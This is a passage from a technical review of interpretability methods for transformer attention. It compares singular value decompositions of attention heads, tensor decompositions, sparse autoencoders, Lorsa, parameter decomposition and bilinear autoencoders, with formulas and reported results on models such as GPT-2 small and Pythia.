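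Results are similar when models are trained from scratch. A six-layer model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

These results answer only half of the objection, because the converted TinyLlama still has softmax attention, so it is not a tensor network. None of these studies converts the attention of a trained model, and softmax has no parameter like $\beta$ that can turn it into a product of two scores. No polynomial reproduces the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model either.

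A converted model may also work differently from the original. When the gate's input is −3, SwiGLU multiplies the other factor by −0.14, which nearly closes the gate, whereas the bilinear version multiplies it by −1.5. Fine-tuning has to find new weights wherever the model relied on closed gates, and those weights may implement different circuits. Pearce and colleagues report only the converted model's loss, so we don't know whether its features match the original's. Researchers who want to study the original can instead fit quadratic functions to its activations, as bilinear autoencoders do.

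Converting only part of a model may also lose some of the benefit. *Reading Why* (2026) reports a test on a small text classifier whose attention uses squared overlaps. Replacing its bilinear feed-forward layer with an ordinary nonlinear one lowered accuracy only from 79.0% to 77.1%. But the contributions the method assigned to individual words no longer added up exactly to the model's score, and their agreement with human annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.46. This is modest support for making the whole model multilinear, because it is one comparison on a small model and even the polynomial version holds the normalisation of its attention fixed.

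Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multilinear models are worth studying as test beds even if nobody deploys them. This is reasonable for now, because the algebra of these models is much better understood than that of a softmax transformer. If researchers can't explain a small multilinear language model, then the softmax and the gates are not the only obstacles to explaining transformers.

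## Do the singular vectors of attention weights have readable meanings?

Some singular vectors of attention weights have readable meanings, mostly in small models. On one grammatical task, automatic descriptions beat chance for 63% of the signals that attention heads receive along their singular vectors in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. This is still better evidence of readable meanings than anyone has for the bonds of a matrix product operator (MPO). The method also works on ordinary trained transformers, which don't have to be rebuilt from multilinear layers first.

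### One bond with fixed coordinates

The SVD of a head's QK or OV matrix is the simplest tensor network for that part of attention, with one bond and a rule that fixes its coordinates. The rule is necessary because of gauge freedom: replacing $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-\top} W_K$, for any invertible $M$, changes no score. The SVD starts from the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, so this freedom does not affect it:

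$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each term multiplies the attending token's component along $u_k$ by the attended token's component along $v_k$. In the OV matrix, the right singular vectors are the directions the head reads, and the left singular vectors are the directions it writes.

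The signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ can still flip together. A term is therefore positive when both projections are positive or both are negative, so one pair of singular vectors can match two unrelated pairs of features.

Rotary encoding complicates this, because it gives the head a different QK matrix, with different singular vectors, for each distance between tokens. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, return to a single matrix by moving the rotation into the token vectors:

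$$\tilde x_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i, \qquad \tilde y_j = W_K^{+} R_j W_K\, x_j.$$

Here $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, for which $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ is the identity. The score $\tilde x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \tilde y_j$ is then exact, but $u_k$ now corresponds to a different direction of the original stream at each position. The choice of matrix is also a convention. Using the matrix for distance 5, $W_Q^{\top} R_5 W_K$, and rotating the keys by $R_{j-5}$ instead of $R_j$ would give the same scores but generally different singular vectors. The OV matrix contains no rotation, so it avoids this problem.

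### From word lists to channels between heads

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected the singular vectors of OV matrices onto the vocabulary and listed the tokens with the highest scores. Many of the lists had an obvious theme. *Traveling Words* (2023) repeated the test with both the left and the right singular vectors. It found no pattern in layer 0 and one readable head in layer 5, which responded to terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11, most heads were readable. Late layers suit this test because little processing separates them from the model's output. An early head may write a direction that matters only to a later head, which a word list would not show.

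In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such directions in GPT-2 small. They used the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads use that signal to steer the mover heads' attention away from the name, and the mover heads copy the other name to the output.

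To find the connections in the weights, they started from the composition score of Elhage and colleagues,

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F},$$

where $W_1$ belongs to the earlier head and $W_2$ to the later one. With whole matrices, heads known to communicate did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became clear when Merullo and colleagues replaced $W_1$ with one term of its SVD at a time. One of the 64 terms of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above that head's average with mover head 9.9.

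They then removed individual terms by setting their singular values to zero. Removing the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head generally lowered the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. Since each term has rank one, its output lies on a line. Moving the output of head 8.10 along its line switched whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. This direction therefore encodes position, which a list of related words would not have shown.

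In the same study, copying the inhibition signals between prompts that differed only slightly removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name on average, and changed the answer in 35% of cases. A direction optimised for the purpose removed 111.5% of the preference and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases, so the singular vectors came fairly close without any training.

The same channels affect a second task. The prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. With three objects, setting three inhibition terms according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This intervention gives the model information about the answer, so the gain shows that the channel controls which object the model selects, not that the model improved at the task.

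Merullo and colleagues found no such channel between previous-token heads and induction heads, which together form the circuit that Taylor built by hand. Their method also could not handle query or key connections in models with rotary position embeddings.

### Tracing a circuit on one prompt

The composition score uses only weights. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked which terms of the QK sum matter on a particular prompt. They added the 64 terms of an attention score from largest to smallest until the sum reached the full score. Across 256 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, this usually took 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three.

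That count alone is weak evidence of structure. If the 64 terms were independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean zero, three or four of them would also be enough to reach a typical positive total, and about nine would be enough for a total two standard deviations above zero. The differences between heads are more informative. A previous-token head mainly used one term, while a duplicate-token head used many, which is expected if it has to compare whole tokens.

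To trace the circuit, they projected the outputs of earlier heads onto the chosen singular vectors and kept the largest contributions. After they filtered the trace to its most frequent connections, 52% of its heads belonged to the known circuit, and it included 69% of that circuit's heads. Subtracting a connection's signal usually made the model worse at the task, and adding more of it usually made the model better. These edits were small, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the stream vectors before and after a local edit.

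Raw scores have a drawback, because adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves the softmax unchanged. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore decompose the difference between one score and the average of the others:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{l \le i,\; l \ne j} s_{il}.$$

This difference is linear in the scores, so it still splits into one term per singular value. It is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of attention.

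### Learned masks and a control for the basis

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for the singular directions that GPT-2 small needs for a task. They gave each direction in the attention and feed-forward weights a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to reproduce the model's predictions with as few directions as possible.

| Task | Directions kept | Same answer as the full model |
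|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 86% |
| Completing a later year | 4.8% | 33% |

The percentages in the second column make the model look simpler than it is. The method kept the masked directions in the OV and feed-forward matrices and fed them activations from a slightly altered prompt, so they could still supply everything the two prompts had in common. The result for years is also poor.

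Ahmad and colleagues examined the directions in mover head 9.6. One separated names from action words, with an average activation of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for action words. Another responded to names, generally more strongly at their first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the prompt. These readings are plausible, but IOI prompts contain few kinds of words, so a direction that separates names from action words in those prompts may do something broader in ordinary text.

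None of this explains why singular vectors should match features at all. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the question in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. Suppose a head should attend only when feature $x$ is in the query token and feature $y$ is in the key token. They prove that training then gives a rank-one QK matrix with

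$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y,$$

where $\Sigma_X = XX^{\top}$ and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query token. $\Sigma_Y$ is the same for the key token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors equal the features.

Otherwise they differ. Suppose the query token has two possible features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the head uses only the first. The formula gives $u_1 = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to the second feature and 37 degrees from the first. This vector detects the first feature without interference from the second, but the stream represents the first feature along a different direction, $(1, 0)$.

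In the toy model, as many as 20 pairs of features aligned with singular vectors at once, partly because the features could move until they were perpendicular. Real features are less free to move because many heads and layers use them. When the researchers froze the toy features and made them nearly as uneven as GPT-2's seem to be, their average cosine with the singular vectors still exceeded 0.75.

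They also ran the control that the 2024 count lacked. In the heads of Pythia-160M's IOI circuit, a few terms grew to dominate the relative scores during training. This concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it comes from the particular directions rather than from a few large singular values. This is the best evidence that the SVD finds directions that a head uses, although it covers only heads already known to matter for one task.

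### How many can a model describe?

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a tracing method called ACC++ and tests what its results mean on a larger scale. Each candidate signal is the output of one earlier component along one singular vector. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on attention after the softmax, then removes them, starting with the largest effect, until the attention falls below a threshold. Most of the resulting signals use only one singular vector.

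A language model then described about 51,000 signals from IOI prompts, using the texts that activated each one most. A judge model used each description to try to tell strongly activating texts from random ones. The table counts a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for strongly activating texts than for random ones.

| Model | Rotary encoding | Interpretable signals | Median accuracy of the judge |
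|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | no | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | yes | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 31% | 0.60 |

For comparison, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.76 in an earlier study with the same kind of test. The descriptions were often too broad. In Gemma, the judge's median recall was 0.80 but its precision was only 0.58, so it also accepted many random texts. It is unclear whether the decline from GPT-2 to Gemma comes from size, rotary encoding or another difference between the models.

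The descriptions did help to explain one known head, mover head 9.9 in GPT-2. This head receives different signals depending on which name comes first, a difference that a label such as "mover head" doesn't capture. If the correct name comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". If it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

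In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured how far each of 800 words shifted a model's answers to 150 questions. Words with a larger effect, such as famous names, had larger projections onto the directions that OV matrices read. This suggests that heads copy more from informative words, but the correlation doesn't show what any one direction means.

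### Right angles, close values and the wrong order

Singular vectors are perpendicular, so they cannot match two overlapping features at once. A head of size 64 also has only 64 pairs of singular vectors, however many features it uses.

Singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are close, as on the bond of an MPO. If the 64 singular values of a head fall from 10 to 0.6 by a constant factor at each step, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before. The plane spanned by two neighbouring vectors is much more stable than either vector, so it is safer to interpret them together.

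Ranking the singular vectors by singular value is a separate problem, because singular values measure the size of the weights, not how much real inputs use them. A term with $\sigma = 10$ and projections of 0.1 on both sides adds 0.1 to the score, while one with $\sigma = 0.5$ and projections of 3 adds 4.5. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues often found that the terms with the smallest singular values made the largest contributions. Ahmad and colleagues likewise reproduced the model's predictions better with learned masks than by keeping the directions with the largest singular values.

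*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives a broader reason not to discard the smallest singular values. It compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected of random matrices. In some types of matrix, both the largest and the smallest singular values depart from the random pattern, and the corresponding singular vectors overlap with directions in which the model's activations vary strongly.

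Weighting the QK matrix on both sides by typical inputs, as LatentLLM does for compression, would rank directions by their effect on attention scores. It would also change the directions, and the ranking would depend on the sample text.

### Do heads share directions?

Some evidence suggests that they do, but it comes from comparing separate SVDs. In 2025, Franco and Crovella found nearly identical singular vectors in several heads. These vectors carry "control signals" that make heads attend to the first token, as heads commonly do when they have no useful information to move. In the toy-model study, Franco and colleagues still list the coordinated use of singular vectors across heads as an open question.

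TensorLLM, LeSTD and LatentLLM decompose several heads jointly, but they evaluate the shared factors by how well the compressed models perform, not by whether the factors have meanings. All three use Tucker forms, whose factors have their own gauge freedom.

A CP decomposition of a layer's stacked QK matrices could in principle find shared directions that separate SVDs miss. For example, two heads might use the same two query directions, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, each paired with its own key direction, with the two key directions perpendicular. If the first head weights both pairs equally and the second gives the $b$ pair twice the weight, the top query-side singular vector is 27 degrees from $a$ in the first head and 46 degrees in the second, while $b$ is 53 degrees from $a$. Neither SVD finds $a$ or $b$, and because their results differ, the heads appear to use different directions.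 The CP decomposition of the two stacked matrices is unique by Kruskal's theorem and recovers both directions.

The uniqueness of the CP decomposition depends on the heads sharing terms. If the 12 heads of a GPT-2 layer share none, an exact CP form has 768 terms, 64 for each head. All 64 terms of a head have the same vector on the head mode, so the k-rank of that factor is 1. Even if the other two factors have the largest possible k-rank, the sum is $1 + 768 + 768 = 1{,}537$, one less than Kruskal's condition requires. The decomposition is not unique, because each head's query and key weights can still change together without altering their product.

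In grouped-query attention, several query heads share a key matrix. Llama-3-8B has four query heads per key matrix, so at any given distance between tokens, the key-side singular vectors of those four heads all lie in the same 128-dimensional space. Separate SVDs of the four heads will generally give four different sets of axes for that space, even if the heads respond to the same features in the keys.

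## How do tensor decompositions compare with sparse dictionaries?

Sparse dictionaries have produced more readable parts of attention than tensor decompositions have. But they need a lot of text to train, usually leave some of the computation unexplained, and can be larger than the layer they describe. The two approaches also overlap, because several dictionary methods are tensor networks with the added rule that only a few terms may be active on any one token.

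### More features than dimensions

A residual stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, but the model probably represents far more than 768 features. It can do this by giving features overlapping directions, as long as only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

The smallest example has three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

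If these are the columns of a matrix $D$, then $DD^{\top} = \tfrac32 \mathbb{1}$. Both singular values equal $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as singular vectors, and the SVD doesn't show where the features are. Choosing the axes by another rule wouldn't help much, since at most one of two perpendicular vectors can match a feature. Truncation is worse, because if we keep only the direction $(1, 0)$, the second and third features both become $-\tfrac12$ and we can't tell them apart.

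A dictionary lists all three directions and relies on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. For an input $x$, it computes the strengths $z = \operatorname{ReLU}(D^{\top}x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs the input as $Dz$. When only the first feature is active, $D^{\top}x = (1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so $z = (1, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is exact. When the first two are active, $z = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel and the input is zero.

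A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary like this from a model's activations:

$$z = \mathcal{S}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(E^{\top}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ keeps only the largest strengths, and training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. For GPT-2 small, *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 dictionary entries, with 64 active on each token. ReLU and $\mathcal{S}$ act on each strength separately, so the entries lack the gauge freedom of a bond.

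A CP decomposition can also recover overlapping directions, as in the earlier example of two heads, but it uses differences between heads, whereas a sparse dictionary uses differences between tokens. Suppose three heads all use the three directions above on the query side, each paired with its own key direction. If the key directions are linearly independent, and so are the weights that the heads give to the pairs, the k-ranks of the three factors are 2, 3 and 3. Their sum is 8, the minimum that Kruskal's condition requires for three terms, so the decomposition recovers all three directions.

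This guarantee is limited in a real layer because there are few heads to compare. With 12 heads and stream vectors of 768 numbers, the k-ranks can add up to at most 1,548, so Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness for at most 773 terms. That is only five more than the number of dimensions, and far below 16,384.

### Dictionaries for what attention writes

An SAE trained on the output of an attention layer finds features in what the layer writes to the stream. If $y_i$ is the output at token $i$ and $e_f$ is the encoder direction of feature $f$, the input to that feature splits exactly by head and by source token:

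$$e_f \cdot y_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; e_f^{\top} W^h_{OV}\, x_j.$$

This is the attention layer's tensor network from before, with the encoder direction attached to its output. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that used such sums and found features that several heads contribute to. An SVD of one head at a time would show only fragments of these features.

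He and colleagues went further and trained a replacement for the whole attention layer. Their design, called Lorsa, has thousands of heads that each read one direction and write one direction:

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_V \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^h_i\, w^h_O.$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z^h_i$ contribute to the output at token $i$. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. In both models, the replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer, so it does not compress the model.

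The OV bond of each Lorsa head has dimension 1. He et al. wanted the query-key bond to be as narrow, but accuracy fell when they shrank it. They kept it at full size and saved parameters by having groups of heads share query and key weights, with 64 heads to a group in Pythia. They point out that a group is then almost an ordinary attention head, except that only some of the 64 values on its OV bond can be active at once. This limit removes the gauge freedom on the OV bond, because rotating the bond would change which values are largest.

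Many Lorsa heads have a recognisable function. One continues a repeated phrase only when the next word is "you", a function split almost evenly between two heads of the original Pythia layer. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. In Llama, six heads retrieve the two numbers in "36+62=", three for each number. For 36, one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits 4 to 6 and one to last digits 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond. He and colleagues found such heads by deleting heads one at a time and measuring the effect on the model's answer.

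Lorsa was also compared with SAEs of the same size trained on the outputs of the same Pythia layers. A language model wrote explanations for 100 heads or features per group, and each group was scored on how well its explanations worked. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and tied in 15. Its advantage is therefore that it shows which tokens its heads attend to, rather than that its features are clearer.

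Lorsa did less well at showing how heads work together. Early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads in different layers that are linked through queries or keys, as in an induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues did find such links in 2021 by simply multiplying weight matrices, though in a much smaller model.

### Attention scores as pairs of features

A dictionary for the residual stream can also help to explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace the two stream vectors in an attention score with their SAE reconstructions and multiply out the result. Write each stream vector as

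$$x_i = \sum_m z_{im}\, d_m + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_m$ is a dictionary entry, $b$ the decoder's bias and $\varepsilon_i$ the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} z_{im}\, M_{mn}\, z_{jn} + (\text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon), \qquad M = D^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, D.$$

The matrix $M$ is the QK matrix contracted with two copies of the dictionary, one on the query side and one on the key side. As a diagram, the main term is a chain of six tensors: the strengths at token $i$, the dictionary, the query weights, the key weights, the dictionary again and the strengths at token $j$. With rotary encoding, $M$ is different for each distance between tokens.

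With 16,384 features, $M$ has 268 million entries for each head, though in GPT-2 small its rank is at most 64, like that of the QK matrix. Sparsity makes $M$ usable because, if 64 features are active at each token, only 4,096 entries matter for any pair of tokens. The expanded QK matrix of Elhage and colleagues is the same construction with token embeddings as the dictionary. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a forum post, applies the construction to layer 13 of a Gemma 2 model, using a public dictionary of about 16,000 features.

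The expansion adds up to the exact score for any dictionary, even a random one, because the terms with $\varepsilon$ make up any difference. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the dictionary is good. Experiments that change the features are more informative.

Kamath and colleagues ran several experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. After a text that mentions Aunt Sally, the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The attention heads responsible seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers chose the 3% to 10% of heads that carried most of the information between "Sally" and the later "Aunt". They then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

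In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set when it didn't. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side flipped the answer from yes to no. The eigenvalues of the QK matrices tended to be positive for the first set of heads and negative for the second, so the weights alone showed whether a head responds to a match or a mismatch. The dictionary was needed to find out which features the head compares.

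Explaining one attention score does not explain why other tokens received less attention, because the softmax makes tokens compete. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lowered the other tokens' scores. The terms with $\varepsilon$ can also hide where features get their information, as they did for the "correct answer" features in a multiple-choice question.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that falls between the SVD and the table of pairs. It splits the space that queries and keys share into low-rank parts that people can interpret. A score is high when the query and key features align within a part. Each part can have several dimensions, so a feature doesn't have to fit on a single axis.

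### Weights as sparsely used parts

The methods above learn a dictionary of activations. Parameter decomposition instead looks for one in the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

An earlier method gave every part a full-size matrix for each weight matrix in the model, which was very expensive. Each part reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, like a term of the SVD, but the parts needn't be perpendicular and there may be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. Infinitely many such sums give the same matrix, so training has to choose among them:

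1. A second neural network looks at the model's activations and gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The method multiplies each part by a number between $g$ and 1. An important part stays on, while an unimportant one can end up anywhere between off and on.
3. Training keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones and makes as many importances as possible zero.

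If the method always switched off all the unimportant parts together, it could create a separate part for every text and switch on the right one each time. Step 2 prevents this by using random numbers to leave the unimportant parts partly on. Parts made for single texts would then interfere with one another and be penalised.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended this to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its version, VPD, also searches for the combination of numbers in step 2 that does the most damage. About 10,000 parts of the model's 24 matrices were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. With only the important parts switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original had reached after 12% of its training.

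In attention, this method produces a Tucker decomposition. If we multiply out the parts of the query and key matrices, the QK matrix of head $h$ at distance $\Delta$ becomes

$$W_Q^{h\top} R_\Delta W_K^h \;\approx\; \sum_{c,c'} v^Q_c \left( u^{Q,h\,\top}_c R_\Delta\, u^{K,h}_{c'} \right) v^{K\,\top}_{c'}.$$

The directions $v^Q_c$ and $v^K_{c'}$ have no head index, so all heads share them as factors. The number in brackets is a core entry specific to one head. LatentLLM compresses attention with a tensor of the same form. It chooses the factors to minimise squared error, which leaves their axes arbitrary, whereas VPD chooses axes that the model uses sparsely.

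In the model's second layer, only 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use, so the core has 720 entries per head at each distance. Together with 226 value parts and 97 output parts, these parts contain about 593,000 numbers, a quarter as many as the four matrices. A dictionary of weights can therefore be smaller than the layer, unlike Lorsa. But this doesn't show that the layer can be compressed, because parts the model can ignore on a given token may not all be safe to delete permanently.

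Most of the query and key parts had sizeable weights in several heads. One query part and one key part, each important on more than 96% of tokens, together made heads attend to recent tokens. Their effect was largest in the head that researchers would normally label the "previous-token head", but removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in other heads too. A less frequent pair linked verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", but often to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

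Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie weights and activations together. Each rank-one part belongs to one feature of an autoencoder on the residual stream and is switched on exactly when that feature is active:

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c, \qquad g_c = 1 \text{ if feature } c \text{ is active, otherwise } 0.$$

Training compares $\hat y$ with the weight matrix's output instead of the whole model's, which makes the method practical for models as large as Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirement that the parts add up to the original matrix.

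Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the IOI circuit, which chooses between names such as "Mary" and "John". In head 8.6, one of the inhibition heads, removing one query part and one key part from the weights strongly suppressed attention to the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues had used the SVD to study what the same head writes to a later head. Both studies found small removable parts in the head, but they looked at different halves of it. Some of the parts Cao and colleagues found were too broad. In another head, they found one for "token after a name", but the circuit needs something like "token after John".

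### Dictionaries with products

An ordinary SAE adds features together, so it has no way to express a meaning that arises only from a combination. Koromilas and colleagues give the example of "star" and "coffee", which together suggest Starbucks. Their PolySAE adds products of features to the decoder. For pairs, the extra term is

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{amn}\, z_m z_n, \qquad B_{amn} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} C_{ar}\, U_{mr}\, U_{nr}.$$

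The second formula is a CP decomposition. A full table of pairs for GPT-2 small would have 206 billion entries, but with $R = 64$, the terms for pairs and triples together enlarge the autoencoder by only about 3%.

Koromilas and colleagues tested how well a single feature could classify texts by topic, language or sentiment. In GPT-2 small, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 67.1 to 77.9. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, it rose only from 67.7 to 68.4. Reconstruction errors were about the same as for ordinary SAEs, so the products seem to make individual features cleaner rather than improve the reconstruction.

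Evidence about the product terms themselves is weaker. Koromilas and colleagues report that the strength of a learned interaction is almost uncorrelated with how often the two features occur together (0.06), while the covariance of ordinary SAE features is strongly correlated with it (0.82). But covariance is computed from joint activity, so its high correlation is almost guaranteed. In a steering test, for 21 of 27 concepts, PolySAE moved GPT-2 towards the combined concept more reliably than an ordinary SAE did. The steering vector, however, was the sum $d_m + d_n$ of the two features' individual directions, so the test did not use the product terms. All these experiments were on the residual stream, and none decomposed an attention layer.

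Bilinear autoencoders move the products to the encoder. In the version by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each feature is a product of two linear functions, $f_m = (l_m \cdot x)(r_m \cdot x)$. The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $xx^{\top}$ of all pairwise products of coordinates, instead of $x$ itself. Stacking the matrices $l_m r_m^{\top}$ gives a three-way tensor in CP form. Training never has to build $xx^{\top}$, because the reconstruction error depends only on the activations $f_m$, the length of $x$ and the overlaps

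$$K_{mn} = (l_m \cdot l_n)(r_m \cdot r_n).$$

For the three features at 120 degrees, $d_1 d_1^{\top}$, $d_2 d_2^{\top}$ and $d_3 d_3^{\top}$ are linearly independent in the three-dimensional space of symmetric two-by-two matrices. The features therefore no longer have to share two dimensions, although they still overlap, with a cosine of $\tfrac14$. However, like a purely quadratic layer, a bilinear autoencoder can't distinguish a feature from its opposite.

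In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) let a feature combine several squared directions, so it can respond to a curved or clustered region of activation space. In Qwen 3.5, one hand-picked feature responds to years and another to words related to the United States. The researchers need activations to train the autoencoder, but can then work out the shape of each region from the autoencoder's weights alone.

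### Unexplained error and unstable features

Even very large dictionaries leave a good deal unexplained. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites an SAE with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions reduced GPT-4's performance to what it had been after 10% of its pretraining compute.

He et al. found that Lorsa and SAEs trained on the same attention layer tend to fail on the same tokens and in similar directions. The two methods may therefore miss the same things, so finding a feature with both isn't independent confirmation of it. Most of the Lorsa heads and SAE features on attention outputs were never active, even after a search for better training settings.

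Features can also depend on the dictionary's size, because a larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, each for a particular context. The VPD study tested this with transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. When the transcoders' dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether it had half or four times its standard capacity. This is good evidence against splitting in VPD, though a stable number doesn't by itself mean that training finds the same parts each time.

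Bilinear autoencoders show a similar ambiguity. When Dooms and colleagues trained them under different assumptions about the shape of features, the autoencoders learned the same input subspace but represented it with different dictionary entries. In the same way, singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can change while the plane they span stays stable.

VPD has other weaknesses. Some of its parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's read direction or against it, an ambiguity that singular vectors share. Parts that VPD classes as unimportant can also matter in combination. The most damaging combination found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 (identical predictions would give zero), and a 160-step search raised this to 25.3.

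Researchers can calculate a truncated SVD's error in the weights exactly from the singular values they drop, but they have to measure a sparse dictionary's error on text. That error may be larger on other kinds of text.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it splits | Training text | Exact? | Unique? | What is left over | Tests by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of a head | weights | none | with all terms | up to signs, if singular values differ | dropped terms | removing terms changes known circuits |
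| Tucker, MPO | weights | none, or a sample | with full bonds | no, because of gauge freedom | truncation error | mostly compression; no known test of bond meanings |
| CP | weights | none | with enough terms | often | fitting error | no known test of meanings |
| SAE | activations | yes | no | no guarantee | reconstruction error | steering features |
| Lorsa | a layer's output | yes | no | no guarantee | prediction error | deleting heads |
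| Pairs of features | attention scores | yes, for the SAE | yes, with error terms | depends on the SAE | error terms | steering features inside the scores |
| VPD | weights | yes | with the remainder | no guarantee | remainder; higher loss with few parts on | removing parts |
| Cao and colleagues' method | weights and activations | yes | no | no guarantee | output error | deleting parts from the weights |
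| PolySAE | activations | yes | no | no guarantee | reconstruction error | steering, outside attention |
| Bilinear autoencoder | products of activations | yes | no | subspace more stable than entries | reconstruction error | mainly visual inspection |

Methods that guarantee an exact or unique decomposition tend to have the weakest evidence that their components are interpretable. The SVD comes closest to having both the guarantee and the evidence, but its singular vectors are orthogonal, so they cannot represent features in superposition.

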